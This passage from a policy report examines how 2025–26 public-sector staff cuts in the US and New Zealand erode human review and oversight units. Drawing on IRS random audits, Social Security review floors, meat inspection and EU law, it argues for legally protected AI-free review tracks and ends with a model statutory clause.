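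The 2025 cuts followed neither model closely. The instruction called for targeting, but most of the losses came from people choosing to resign or retire. Levine had warned about this in 1978. He wrote that hiring freezes are popular because they hurt nobody already on the payroll, but that they take the choice of where to cut away from managers, and that people with good prospects elsewhere are the most likely to leave. Reviewers who can assess an AI system's decisions probably have such prospects.

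Levine's second article describes another trap. An organization with money to spare can afford analysts but sees little need for them. Once it starts shrinking, it needs their analysis but can no longer pay for it. A team that measures an AI's errors faces the same problem, because the agency will rely on the AI most when it is losing staff, which is also when the team is most likely to be cut.

Decades later, *New development* (van Helden, Raudla and Van Dooren, 2025) still describes a "paradox of ambitious intentions and poor outcomes" in government workforce cuts.

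### Why prevention loses to relief

Politicians also have an electoral reason to cut prevention first. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with presidential election results, county by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

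An AI-free track is a form of preparedness. A minister who closes one and later announces refunds for people the AI wrongly charged may get more credit for the refunds than she would have for preventing the errors. The comparison with disaster preparedness is imperfect, since hurricanes lead the news and most voters will never hear of a claims review office. But that obscurity makes the office even easier to cut.

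In *The Austerity Paradox*, a study of city governments after the 2008 financial crisis, Overmans writes that citizens respond immediately when a city cuts a specific service. Officials who want to avoid complaints will therefore prefer cuts that nobody notices. If an agency cut independent appeals from a review track, people who have lost a benefit would notice, but nobody outside the agency would miss the random sample.

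### The reformers' case and what the cuts saved

Supporters of the cuts have serious arguments. OPM objected that under the old layoff rules, a strong performer could lose her job while a weaker colleague with more years of service stayed. Attrition also let some agencies avoid forcing people out. The Center Square reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had planned a large reduction in force but abandoned it by July 2025, after nearly 30,000 people left through attrition and voluntary departures.

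Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the same outlet that many cuts fell on activities "simply duplicative of what state governments were doing anyway". He estimated the saving at about $41 billion a year, just over 2 percent of the federal deficit, and said the cuts "hardly affected the deficit". That saving is about $160,000 for each of the 256,000 jobs, which is plausible once pensions and other benefits are included.

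If each of the 129,000 people who took deferred resignation spent six months on paid leave at that rate, the leave cost about $10 billion, or three months of savings. Lost revenue could cost more. Desmond Lachman of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Center Square that a government shouldn't fire the people who enforce taxes. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022. If the cuts widened that gap by about 6 percent, the lost revenue would cancel the whole $41 billion saving.

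Closing review tracks could add very little to such a total. At $160,000 a post, closing review teams with 1,000 members across the government would save $160 million a year, or 0.4 percent of Edwards's figure. But the small saving is a weak defence by itself. A reformer can fairly reply that the 256,000 jobs were made up of small teams that could each have made the same argument, so a track's defenders also need to show what it finds.

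### New Zealand's cuts of 2026

New Zealand is making its cuts mainly through operating budgets, which are to fall by 2 percent in the first year and 5 percent in each of the next two. In May 2026, Finance Minister Nicola Willis announced that the public service would lose about 8,700 roles by mid-2029, a 14 percent reduction that would leave 55,000 full-time posts. B2B News reports projected savings of NZ$2.4 billion. Teachers, doctors, nurses, police and defence personnel are excluded.

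According to B2B News, the government argues that the public service grew by 34 percent between 2017 and 2024 without results to match. AI isn't among the reasons reported for the cuts, so a review track can be at risk even if nobody in government believes AI has made it unnecessary.

Under this method, each agency has to find its own savings, and the exclusions show which savings the government wants to avoid. The three budget cuts add up to 11.6 percent. If an agency spends 80 percent of its budget on services it feels unable to touch, the other 20 percent has to shrink by 58 percent. A review track would almost certainly be in that 20 percent. The agency could cut it without any minister having to call it duplicative, as OMB and OPM's guidance invited US officials to do.

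Cutting posts may also save less than it appears to. Victoria University of Wellington's *Return of the ‘consultocracy’* (2023), written before an earlier round of cuts, argued that the number of public servants has no simple link to what government costs, and that job cuts meant to save money usually backfire. Agencies that lose staff may hire consultants to do the same work. This objection is weaker now that spending on contractors and consultants has fallen from NZ$940 million to NZ$611 million in a year, but that fall also means an agency would struggle to replace its lost reviewers with contractors.

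New Zealand's employment law gives staff some protection. *Slash and burn doesn’t signal reform or efficiency*, by the law firm Buckett Law, argues that "blanket, numbers-driven cuts" have failed in court when agencies ignored proper process and their duty of good faith. The firm opposes the cuts but accepts that governments can restructure. An agency that consults its reviewers properly can still close their unit.

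## What happened to US review and oversight staff in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 cuts in the United States affected several offices that checked other people's work. None was an AI-free review track. Most had firmer legal backing than such a track would have, but some had also made political enemies, which an obscure review unit might avoid.

### Education's research institute

The Institute of Education Sciences, the Department of Education's research arm, collects the national school statistics that Congress requires and evaluates whether federally funded programs work. The department's Office of Inspector General counted 191 employees there in January 2025 and 30 at the end of March. Of those who left, 131 were laid off and 30 left in other ways. The layoffs hit 24 of the institute's 30 suboffices, and all 24 ended up empty, including those that produced the required statistics. In July, three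 national centers were still on the organization chart with between one and three employees each. The inspector general couldn't determine what those employees were doing.

The department also terminated 97 of the institute's contracts, worth $1.1 billion in total, and later restored two. One of those two paid for US participation in three international tests of reading and other skills. Some of the studies the department ended appear to have been required by law.

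Smaller oversight units elsewhere in the department also lost all their staff, including six of the eight divisions that oversaw colleges in the federal student aid program and the unit that followed up on outside audits. Auditors could still report misspent grants, but the people who tracked whether anyone had fixed the problem were gone. About 19 percent of senior executives left, compared with 40 percent of the department's whole workforce.

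The department objected that it was still carrying out its legal duties. The inspector general replied that the department had supplied no evidence of this and left the report unchanged. Other staff may have taken over the work of an empty suboffice, but only the department could have shown who was doing it, and it had restricted the inspector general's access to documents and staff.

### Education's civil-rights office

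The department's Office for Civil Rights investigates discrimination complaints against schools and colleges, so its staff resemble reviewers who hear disputed cases. In March 2025 the department sent layoff notices to 299 of the office's roughly 575 staff. It closed 7 of the 12 regional offices and gave their cases to the other 5, according to GAO's *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights*, published in January 2026. The inspector general, working from a different staff list, counted 291 layoffs among 598 employees.

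The department put the 299 on paid leave and barred them from working. It planned to dismiss them in June, but a federal court blocked the dismissals in May and issued a second order in June that specifically covered the civil-rights staff. The Supreme Court suspended the May order in July. The June order stayed in force until an appeals court suspended it on September 29. By then the department had brought back only 85 people. It sent layoff notices to another 137 in October. If it had completed all its planned layoffs, about 60 staff would have remained.

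GAO estimated that salaries and benefits for the idled staff cost $28.5 million to $38 million between March 21 and December 12. OMB and OPM guidance required a written estimate of the layoffs' costs and savings. Officials told GAO that they had analysed these and briefed OMB orally, but had documented nothing because the situation kept changing. Therefore, nobody outside the department can check whether the layoffs would have saved money.

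In December 2025 the department began recalling the 247 people still on leave so they could help with existing complaints, but said it still intended to dismiss them. In January 2026 it withdrew the layoffs and returned staff to their posts. It didn't tell GAO how many came back.

Officials also said that the office had kept up with its workload without these staff, but its own figures make that hard to accept. From March 11 to September 23, 2025, the office received 9,269 complaints and resolved 7,072, so its backlog grew by about 2,200. It dismissed about 90 percent of the complaints it resolved. That share was 49 percent in the 2010–11 school year and 81 percent in 2019–20, and policy changes had raised it before, so the loss of staff may explain only part of the increase. An office can resolve complaints much faster by dismissing them than by investigating them, and a count of resolved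 complaints doesn't show how many were dismissed. Similarly, if a review track reported only how many disputed cases it closed, readers couldn't tell how many it had investigated.

The court orders preserved some capacity. By late November 2025, only 52 of the 299 had left for good, so the department still had most of its investigators when it decided it wanted them. If it had dismissed them in June as planned, it would have had to recruit and train replacements.

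### Three Homeland Security offices

In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to close three oversight offices that Congress had created. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated complaints about the department's own conduct. The Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman inspected detention centers and took complaints from detainees. The Citizenship and Immigration Services Ombudsman helped people who had problems with their immigration applications. Nearly all of the offices' roughly 300 staff received layoff notices. The department called the offices "internal adversaries" that slowed its operations, and described their roles as redundant.

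A shortage of money is unlikely to explain why the department's leaders chose not to keep the offices. The 300 posts were roughly 0.1 percent of its workforce, which shrank by only 0.9 percent overall.

The claim of redundancy had some basis, because the department's inspector general can also investigate abuse. But an inspector general chooses which problems to examine, while a detainee could bring a complaint to the ombudsman's staff and expect them to look at it. The closure froze about 600 civil-rights cases, according to press reports.

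The two accusations also call for different answers. Defenders of an office accused of wasting money by repeating another's work can show what it finds that the other misses. But if leaders object to an office because it gets in their way, evidence that it finds a lot will make them more hostile. An AI-free track could face the same reaction if its results embarrassed a minister who had promised that the AI would work.

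Three advocacy groups sued in April 2025, arguing that the executive can't abolish offices that Congress has established. The department replied that it would continue to perform the functions the law required. It would be hard to prove that the department had broken that promise. The statute behind the civil-rights office, for example, lists duties such as reviewing allegations of abuse but sets no minimum number of staff, so a court would have to decide how many are enough.

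### Auditors at the IRS

The effects of cutting a checking unit are easiest to measure at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), because audits bring in money. Tax law lets the IRS decide how many returns to audit. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* gives figures from the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS. The number of staff who audit returns or collect unpaid tax rose from 20,098 in September 2023 to 27,217 a year later, as the IRS spent extra money from a 2022 law. It then fell to 19,612 by September 2025 and 17,517 by January 2026.

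In the fiscal year to September 2025, the IRS started 30 percent fewer audits of individuals than the year before, and 27 percent fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000. Revenue from audits fell by 35 percent, from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion. Uncertainty contributed to these declines. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the division for small businesses and the self-employed, which usually brings in the largest share of enforcement revenue, put new audits on hold from March to September 2025 because it didn't know what resources it would have.

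Measuring from 2024 makes the fall look steeper, because audit revenue had jumped by 41 percent that year. Compared with 2023, audit revenue in 2025 was only about 8 percent lower, and staffing was about 2 percent lower. One could fairly describe the cuts through September 2025 as mostly undoing a recent expansion, but less so by January 2026, when staffing was 13 percent below its 2023 level.

Taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12 percent in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to *Tax Enforcement Weakened After Trump Job Cuts, IRS Data Shows*, carried by The Jackpot.

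Neither number is a good measure of audits. The record came largely from individual income tax, most of which people pay without being audited. Enforcement revenue includes both money from audits and the collection of debts the IRS already knows about. Collections grew in the years to 2025 mainly because the agency had resumed sending automated notices, and the 12 percent rise may have a similar cause. A machine can send a reminder about a known debt, but a person has to find unreported income before the IRS can collect tax on it. The inspector general expects the effects of the staff losses to become clearer over time, which is plausible because an audit that never started in 2025 might not have brought in money until 2027.

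The cuts probably lost more money than they saved. Edwards's estimate implies a saving of $160,000 per post, or about $1.2 billion a year for the 7,605 posts vacated by September 2025. Audit revenue alone fell by $3.5 billion. Some of that drop would have happened anyway after an exceptional year, but if staff losses caused even about a third of it, they cancelled the saving. If a unit that pays for itself can shrink this fast, a favourable cost-benefit calculation won't necessarily protect a review track, especially when many of the errors it finds are wrongful refusals that cost the agency money to correct.

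The IRS soon had to refill some posts. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* reports that about 30 percent of all IRS staff left, and that hiring about 2,000 people by January 2026 reduced the net loss only to 28 percent.

### Random tax audits, from 1969 to AI

The IRS also has a program that closely resembles an AI-free measuring sample. Since 1969 it has scored tax returns with a formula and audited those where an audit seems most likely to change the tax due. To build and update the formula, it needs to know what auditors would find in all kinds of returns, including those with low scores. It therefore also audited a random sample, every three years for individuals until 1988. The IRS says the formula cut the share of audits that found nothing to change from over 46 percent in 1969 to about 15 percent in 1992.

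The next round was to be the largest ever, covering about 153,000 individual and business returns, but the IRS postponed it indefinitely on October 23, 1995. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996) attributes the decision to budget problems and to pressure from Congress, taxpayer groups and tax preparers over the cost and burden. The burden was real because a random audit can fall on someone who has done nothing wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, still compares such people to guinea pigs.

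The program's ambitious design made it easier to attack. The IRS wanted reliable results for small areas of the country as well as for the nation. GAO calculated that the agency could drop up to 119,000 of the 153,000 returns and still measure compliance nationally. A plan for 34,000 audits would still have had critics, but it would have cost far less and troubled far fewer people.

Cancelling the sample didn't stop any regular audits. The IRS kept using a formula based on 1988 returns, which its officials expected to become less accurate by about 1998 as tax law and taxpayers' behaviour changed. GAO warned that the number of honest taxpayers facing pointless audits would then rise. The IRS had already stopped scoring partnerships because its data on them were too old. If the sample used to measure an AI's errors ended, the AI's output would probably still look normal while the error estimate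 got older every year.

The IRS resumed random audits under a new name, the National Research Program, starting with individual returns for 2001. This left a 13-year gap in the data on individuals. The IRS had hoped to check more of the returns without meeting the taxpayer, but examiners chose face-to-face audits for nearly 90 percent of the 46,007 cases, according to Laffie's *National Research Program*. In 2007 the agency switched to smaller, yearly samples of about 13,000 individual returns, which it could combine over several years. GAO had listed this option in 1996.

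The samples have since shrunk further. FedScoop reports about 8,000 audits for 2019 returns, 1,500 for 2020 and 4,000 for 2021, the latest year in its account. For a simple random sample, going from 46,007 cases to 4,000 makes the margin of error about 3.4 times as wide. The IRS has tried to compensate by using AI to help choose the returns for half of the 2019 sample and all of the 2020 and 2021 samples.

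This can work if every return keeps a known chance of selection, because analysts can then weight the results to represent all taxpayers. But the aim is to spend fewer audits on returns the AI rates as low-risk, which is where its blind spots would show up. GAO's *Tax Gap*, published in 2024, found that the IRS had adopted the new method before fully evaluating it and had no written plan for the evaluation. The agency could still return to the old method, at least until the evaluation. An agency that uses AI to pick the cases for an AI-free track should also keep a purely random portion, even a small one.

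Human auditors also miss unreported income. The IRS adjusts its random-audit results to account for this, and GAO notes that the adjustment raises the estimated tax lost to individuals' under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

In 2024, fewer than 10 people in the IRS's research group produced the agency's estimates of unpaid tax, alongside other work. The same group runs the AI sampling. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* reports that the group told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked at least part-time on AI. A few resignations could cause a program this small to fail, without a public decision like the one in 1995.

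### Nuclear security

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, mostly through contractors. Its federal employees oversee about 70,000 contractor staff, providing a second check on work that the contractors also check themselves. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, released in October 2026, reports that the agency's federal workforce fell 11.9 percent, from 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 to 1,755 in early 2026. At the time, the agency had its heaviest workload since the Cold War.

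No one had singled the agency out for cuts. The hiring freeze exempted national security posts, and the agency's budget for salaries and expenses had risen from $475 million to $525 million. Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog post on GAO's findings, says the agency laid nobody off. But the agency had stopped its workforce planning in response to presidential directives, and it hired only 35 people in a year in which 256 left, 112 of them through deferred resignation.

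Officials told GAO that staff losses had forced them to scale back some federal oversight, including that of nuclear material security. At one field office, the number of staff doing this work fell by about 40 percent. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) also reports the cutback.

The agency was short of staff before 2025. In 2024, GAO found that the agency planned to request funding for about 200 fewer positions than it had determined it needed in a 2020 study. Officials now hope to make up for some of the losses with technology, including AI, but told GAO that a lack of expertise and the rules for classified settings limit its use. If they succeed, AI will replace a human check because staff have left, without the kind of comparison that Sweden's breast-screening trial made first.

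Rebuilding such a staff is slow. At the Energy Department office that oversees nuclear waste cleanup, the share of vacant posts rose from 17 percent in GAO's 2024 report to 45 percent at the end of fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026) reports that several sites are short of people in two key jobs, and that new staff in both need a year or more of training to become fully qualified.

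### Singled out or shrinking with everything else

Comparing a unit's losses with those of the larger body around it can help show whether a cut was targeted or general. The Education figures run to March 31, 2025, and count people on leave as losses. The IRS figures are departures before any rehiring. For the nuclear agency, the last column shows the net fall in staff across the 22 large agencies that GAO studied.

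| Unit | What it checks | Loss in the unit | Loss in the larger body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education research institute | Whether programs work | 84% | 40% |
| Education civil-rights office | Schools' compliance with discrimination law | 58% | 40% |
| Three Homeland Security offices | The department's treatment of people | Nearly all | 0.9% |
| IRS revenue agents | Tax returns | 33% | 30% |
| NNSA | Contractors at nuclear sites | 11.9% | 11.3% |

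The Education and Homeland Security departments cut their oversight units much more deeply than the rest of their staff. The IRS and the nuclear agency also lost oversight staff, but at about the same rate as other employees. A review track therefore needs protection both from leaders who dislike it and from hiring freezes imposed by people who don't know it exists. An exemption from a freeze doesn't help a unit whose department's leaders want to eliminate it, and political allies are little use if the agency isn't hiring.

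The table doesn't show how much each motive contributed to the cuts. The president had ordered the education secretary to work toward closing the whole department, so its research institute faced political hostility, a search for savings and a weak legal position. At the IRS, extra funding from the 2022 law was also running out, and was gone by the end of 2025. Legal backing doesn't explain the pattern either. Congress had required the institute's statistics and had created the Homeland Security offices by name, yet these units lost the most. The laws gave staff and outside groups grounds to sue, but in the civil-rights office, lawsuits preserved salaries for months while most of the reviewers were at home, not working.

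These are also cases that drew the attention of auditors, judges or reporters. A two-person team that measured an AI's errors could be cut without any of them noticing, so the known cases probably understate how often small checks are lost. The comparison also leaves out checkers with much stronger legal protection, such as the meat inspectors without whom a slaughterhouse may not operate.

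## Writing the protection into law

A law can protect human review by setting a statutory floor, which is a minimum number or share of reviews or staff, or by imposing a general duty to review enough cases. It can also impose a hard stop, which bars an activity from proceeding until a human reviewer has acted, or give individuals a right to demand a human decision. US disability benefits allow an unusually direct comparison of floors and general duties because one agency does the same kind of review under each, and also under no duty at all.

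### One agency under three kinds of duty

The Social Security Administration pays disability benefits through two programs: disability insurance, for people who have worked and paid in, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), for people with very little income. State agencies decide most claims. Federal reviewers then recheck some of the awards before the first payment goes out, a step called pre-effectuation review. They also recheck some continuances, which are decisions that a person already on benefits is still disabled.

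The table draws on the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal 2024 and the agency's fiscal 2023 report. The last column is the estimated lifetime savings divided by the number of reviews.

| Decision | Legal duty | Reviewed, 2023 | Reviewed, 2024 | Saved per review, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
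| Disability insurance awards | At least 50% | 50.8% | 51.1% | $3,300 |
| Adult SSI awards | At least 50% | 50.6% | 51.8% | $380 |
| Disability insurance continuances | Enough for high accuracy | 2.6% | 2.5% | $1,100 |
| SSI-only continuances | None | 0% | 0% | – |

In both years, coverage was just above the legal minimum of 50 percent. In 2024 the agency did 354,496 award reviews, only about 9,000 more than required, so managers were evidently treating the minimum as a target.

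The annual report describes the duty on continuances as reviewing a "sufficient number" of them. The law's wording, as reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determinations*, is "to the extent necessary to assure a high level of accuracy". The agency can argue that reviewing 2.5 percent meets that standard, since reviewers sent back only 1.9 percent of the continuances they checked, compared with 4.1 percent of the awards. A court would find it hard to disagree, because the US Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that courts can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. A duty to review half of all awards is much closer to requiring a discrete action than a duty to review enough of them.

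Savings don't explain the gap in coverage. Reviewing a continuance saved nearly three times as much as reviewing an SSI award, yet the agency reviewed half of the SSI awards and hardly any continuances. These figures are averages, and an extra continuance review might save less. Even so, an agency that considered only savings would probably move some reviewers from SSI awards to continuances.

The floor also made the number of reviews grow with the workload. Between 2023 and 2024, awards rose by 10 percent and reviews of awards by 11.5 percent. The agency's direct spending per review stayed at about $167, which suggests it did not meet the floor by making each review more superficial.

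Congress has applied both a numeric floor and a general duty to the review of continuances. According to the U.S. Code's *Editorial Notes*, the floor from fiscal 1983 was 65 percent of all state decisions that a person was disabled, a wording that included continuances. In 1990 Congress set a 50 percent floor for awards and put the other decisions, including continuances, under the general duty. Reviews under that duty now cover 2.5 percent of continuances.

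### What the reviews save, and for whom

In fiscal 2024 the reviews cost $74 million, including $14 million for appeals. The agency estimates that the reviews will save federal programs $919 million over the lifetimes of the people affected, or about $12 for every dollar spent. Reviewers changed about 1.6 percent of the awards they checked.

The agency expects appeals to undo almost half of those changes, leaving about 3,200 of roughly 5,700 reversals in place. Some of the other 2,500 people may win because their health has worsened or they send new evidence, but all of them have to appeal to get a benefit that a state agency had already awarded them.

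The savings depend on which decisions the law requires reviewers to check. The floor covers only awards, so a reviewer who finds an error usually stops or reduces a payment. Checking refusals would add to federal spending if reviewers found people who should have been paid. Social Security does review some refusals, but the Social Security Administration's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), part of its staff manual, calls these reviews discretionary. State agencies have to correct the errors found, but those errors don't count against their accuracy scores.

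The review's record is therefore weak evidence that a floor would protect an AI-free track. Congress may have kept this floor for decades because the review saves $12 for every dollar spent on it, an argument that will never apply to a track that looks for wrongful refusals.

### How the cases are chosen and checked

The law requires the agency to select, as far as feasible, the awards most likely to be wrong. A predictive model selects them, and people check them. The Social Security Administration (2024) lists the model as a machine-learning system in its inventory of AI uses.

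Reviewing the riskier half of awards is a sensible way to catch errors, but the results can't show how often state agencies are wrong overall. If reviewers change 1.6 percent of awards in that half, the rate in the other half is probably lower. To measure errors, Social Security has a separate program of quality assurance reviews, which its regulations require.

The model selects a case when the state agency enters its decision, and the award is on hold until the review is over. The Social Security Administration's *Introduction to the Federal Quality Review* (2026) explains that any review unit in the country can take any case, so the work can continue if one office loses its staff. According to the Administration's *Quality Review Process* (2026), the reviewer reads the whole electronic file and checks whether the evidence supports the decision. If it does, the payment goes ahead. If not,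 the reviewer can first consult a medical or psychological contractor, then corrects the case or returns it to the state agency with an explanation. The state agency can dispute the finding.

The manual warns reviewers not to decide the case afresh or substitute their own judgment. They start from someone else's answer and ask whether it is defensible, so their job is closer to approving an AI's proposal than to deciding a case without one. A legislature that copied the word "review" from this law would get that weaker check.

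The law doesn't require reviewers to work without AI either. Some state examiners use a tool called IMAGEN, which finds and organizes key evidence in medical records, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). If IMAGEN missed an important page and the federal reviewer relied on it too, the examiner and the reviewer could both miss the same evidence without anyone breaking the law.

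### Whether the floor survived 2025

The fiscal 2024 figures end in September 2024, before the agency lost more than a tenth of its staff, so they can't show whether it still met the minimum with fewer people.

In February 2025 the Social Security Administration broke up its Office of Analytics, Review, and Oversight, which ran the model that selects awards for review. In *Social Security Announces Change to Improve Agency Operations and Strengthen Protections* (2025), the agency called the office's functions "critical" and moved them to other parts of the agency. Outsiders can't easily tell from headcounts how many reviewers remained. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026) warns that staffing by office may not be comparable with earlier years because several reorganizations in 2025 closed offices and created new ones.

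The review duty outlasted the office. In March 2026 the staff manual still required a unit called Disability Quality Review to check at least half of all awards. A required minimum number of reviews can survive a reorganization even when a law protecting a named office might not, because the minimum applies no matter who does the work. But the Education Department's empty offices show that a duty can remain in law with nobody to perform it, so the manual is weak evidence that the reviews are still happening.

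### Hard stops: meat plants and food factories

Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, a slaughterhouse can't sell its meat unless federal inspectors have examined the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards, so it can't run its line if no inspector turns up.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most other food, has frequency targets instead. A 2011 law requires it to inspect high-risk US food facilities at least every three years and the others at least every five. A factory whose inspection is overdue keeps operating. GAO reported in January 2025 that FDA had not met its inspection targets since fiscal 2018. In July 2024 FDA had 432 food investigators, with 90 percent of posts filled, so it was short-staffed even before the 2025 cuts.

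Two earlier budget crises show the difference. In 2013, automatic spending cuts hit both inspection services. The Department of Agriculture said it would have to send meat inspectors home without pay for up to 15 days, which would have closed about 6,300 plants and cost the industry more than $10 billion in production. Congress gave the meat inspection service an extra $55 million, and the inspectors stayed at work. The White House had also warned that FDA might do 2,100 fewer inspections, but that would not have forced any factory to close. During the government shutdown of 2018–19, meat inspectors worked without pay, while FDA suspended routine inspections of domestic food facilities and later recalled some inspectors for high-risk ones.

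The 2025 cuts are harder to interpret. The Department of Agriculture exempted food safety inspectors from its hiring freeze. In March, the health department announced 3,500 job cuts at FDA but said they wouldn't affect inspectors. Both groups were officially protected, but only Agriculture's inspectors were backed by a law that stops production when they are absent. FDA also laid off support staff who arranged inspectors' travel, and inspectors can do less without them. An exemption from a hiring freeze doesn't keep posts filled either, as the nuclear security agency's losses showed.

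Even if meat inspection lost fewer people, that wouldn't prove that the law was the reason. Officials may have protected meat inspectors because they regard food safety as essential, as they apparently did for FDA's inspectors. The jobs also differ in pay, training and travel, which affect how many people resign. The 2013 episode is better evidence, because the same cuts hit both services at once and Congress was reacting to the prospect of closed plants. But the hard stop worked then through a wealthy industry that would lose money every day without inspectors, and people wrongly refused benefits have far less influence than that industry.

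A hard stop also needs a definition of what the human has to do. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture tested a system in which plant employees examined carcasses while federal inspectors watched them. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that watching other people inspect did not count as inspection. The department then put a federal inspector at the end of each line, and the same court accepted that in 2002. The law still guarantees an inspector, but under the poultry system introduced in 2014 a line can run at 140 birds a minute, which gives the inspector less than half a second per bird.

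Officials who want an AI to do the work while a person watches could make the department's original argument. If the law required a human to "decide" each case, the 2000 ruling would help anyone who challenged those officials, but the 2002 ruling would help the officials if they had someone glance at every case at the end.

### Rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorizes. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. An authorizing law must include its own suitable safeguards.

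The word "solely" lets an agency avoid the rule by having an official approve the AI's answers. Courts have narrowed this loophole somewhat. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic. These rulings require more of the approver, but neither requires a reviewer who works without the AI's output.

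The right to a fresh human decision creates work only when people use it. If 1 percent of the hypothetical agency's 120,000 applicants used it, the agency would need 1.6 reviewers. If few people could find the request form, it might need half a reviewer. GDPR normally gives an agency a month to respond to a request, so one that gets many requests has some reason to keep staff. But reviewing disputed cases, including these, can't replace reviewing a random sample.

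Governments can also move human review from before a decision to after it. The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025 and now permits solely automated decisions in many more situations, provided people can ask for human intervention afterwards.

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on the people who oversee AI. For high-risk systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits, the organization using the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system's design must let them override or stop it and help them stay alert to automation bias. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The duties give overseers good grounds to demand time and training, but they don't specify how many overseers there must be and are written for overseers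 who can see the AI's output.

One provision in the Act does set a minimum number of reviewers. When an AI identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This applies to each match, with exceptions for some police and border uses. However, both reviewers are still checking a match that the AI proposed.

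The Brussels region took a different approach in an ordinance on digital government adopted in January 2024. It requires public bodies to offer alternatives to their online services, including physical counters, telephone and post. Campaign groups challenged the ordinance at Belgium's Constitutional Court, arguing that the guarantee was too weak. The right to a counter secures at least some staff, because someone has to work there. But a body could open its counter for only two mornings a week, and the official there could read the AI's answer from a screen.

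The GDPR right and the AI Act's general oversight duty therefore guarantee a procedure but let the agency decide how many people to employ for it. The Brussels ordinance guarantees that a human is present, but not that they judge independently. An AI-free track needs both human presence and independent judgment, so a law has to specify each separately.

### A model clause

The following clause is for the invented agency that decides 120,000 cases a year. Other agencies would need different numbers.

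1. In each quarter, unaided reviewers must decide at least 1 percent of all cases in which the agency grants, refuses, changes or ends a benefit, and never fewer than 300 cases.
2. A reviewer is unaided if he or she has not seen any AI output about the case, or any decision based on it, and uses no software that selects, ranks, summarizes or assesses the evidence.
3. An office that does not run the AI must draw these cases at random from all decisions, whoever or whatever would otherwise make them. The agency must record the AI's answer in the same cases and hide it from the reviewer.
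4. The agency must have at least four trained reviewers, each doing this work for at least half of their time. A reviewer on leave for more than 30 days does not count. The agency must advertise a vacancy within 30 days, despite any general limit on hiring.
5. The head of the agency may reduce the minimum to 150 cases for one quarter in any year, after publishing the reasons and evidence of a good-faith effort to fill the posts.
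6. If the agency misses the minimum for two quarters in a row, it may not use AI output to refuse, reduce or end a benefit unless an unaided reviewer has reached the same decision. This limit ends when the agency has met the minimum for a full quarter.
7. Anyone whose benefit the agency refuses, reduces or ends in breach of paragraph 6 may demand an unaided decision and ask a court to order it.
8. Every five years, a body independent of the agency must publish an evaluation of the track and recommend whether to change the minimum. The minimum stays in force until the legislature changes it.

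The definition in paragraph 2 allows some AI. Social Security's 2024 AI inventory has 14 entries, including software that reads handwriting on forms. A reviewer who reads the typed version is still judging the evidence alone. Software that marks pages as duplicates is a harder case. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that one person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages and cites an estimate that about half is redundant. Removing duplicates would save reviewers a lot of time, but if the software wrongly discarded a page, the reviewer would never know. The clause bans such software, though a legislature could reasonably allow it.

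The 1 percent share is far below Social Security's 50 percent because it serves a different purpose, which is to estimate the error rate. The clause requires about 1,200 cases a year, enough to estimate a 3 percent error rate to within about 1 percentage point. Deciding half of all cases unaided, at 2 hours each, would take 80 reviewers. The minimum of 300 cases a quarter keeps the sample large enough to be useful if the caseload falls.

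The law also has to specify which decisions the required share is measured against. Social Security's floor applies to awards as a whole, so the agency can go below half in any one group. In 2024 it reviewed only 43.3 percent of initial awards to people who qualified for disability insurance alone, and made up the difference with other awards. Both the floor and the general duty cover only decisions by state agencies. Perrine (2026), in *Update on Medical Continuing Disability Review Processing*, announced that Social Security would begin moving medical reviews of people already on benefits from the states to a federal unit. As the law is worded, the duty to check continuances would not cover those decided by that unit. Perrine's stated reasons were stronger oversight and shorter waits for new applicants, and the agency planned to hire more staff for the work, so nothing suggests it was trying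 to escape review. An agency could still do so deliberately by moving cases to a contractor or to the AI itself, which is why paragraph 3 says "whoever or whatever".

The clause has to require random selection explicitly because an efficient manager will prefer to check the riskiest cases, as Social Security's law requires. The agency may also target risky cases, but those reviews don't count toward the minimum. Paragraph 1 includes refusals because a sample of awards would reveal only the errors that cost the government money.

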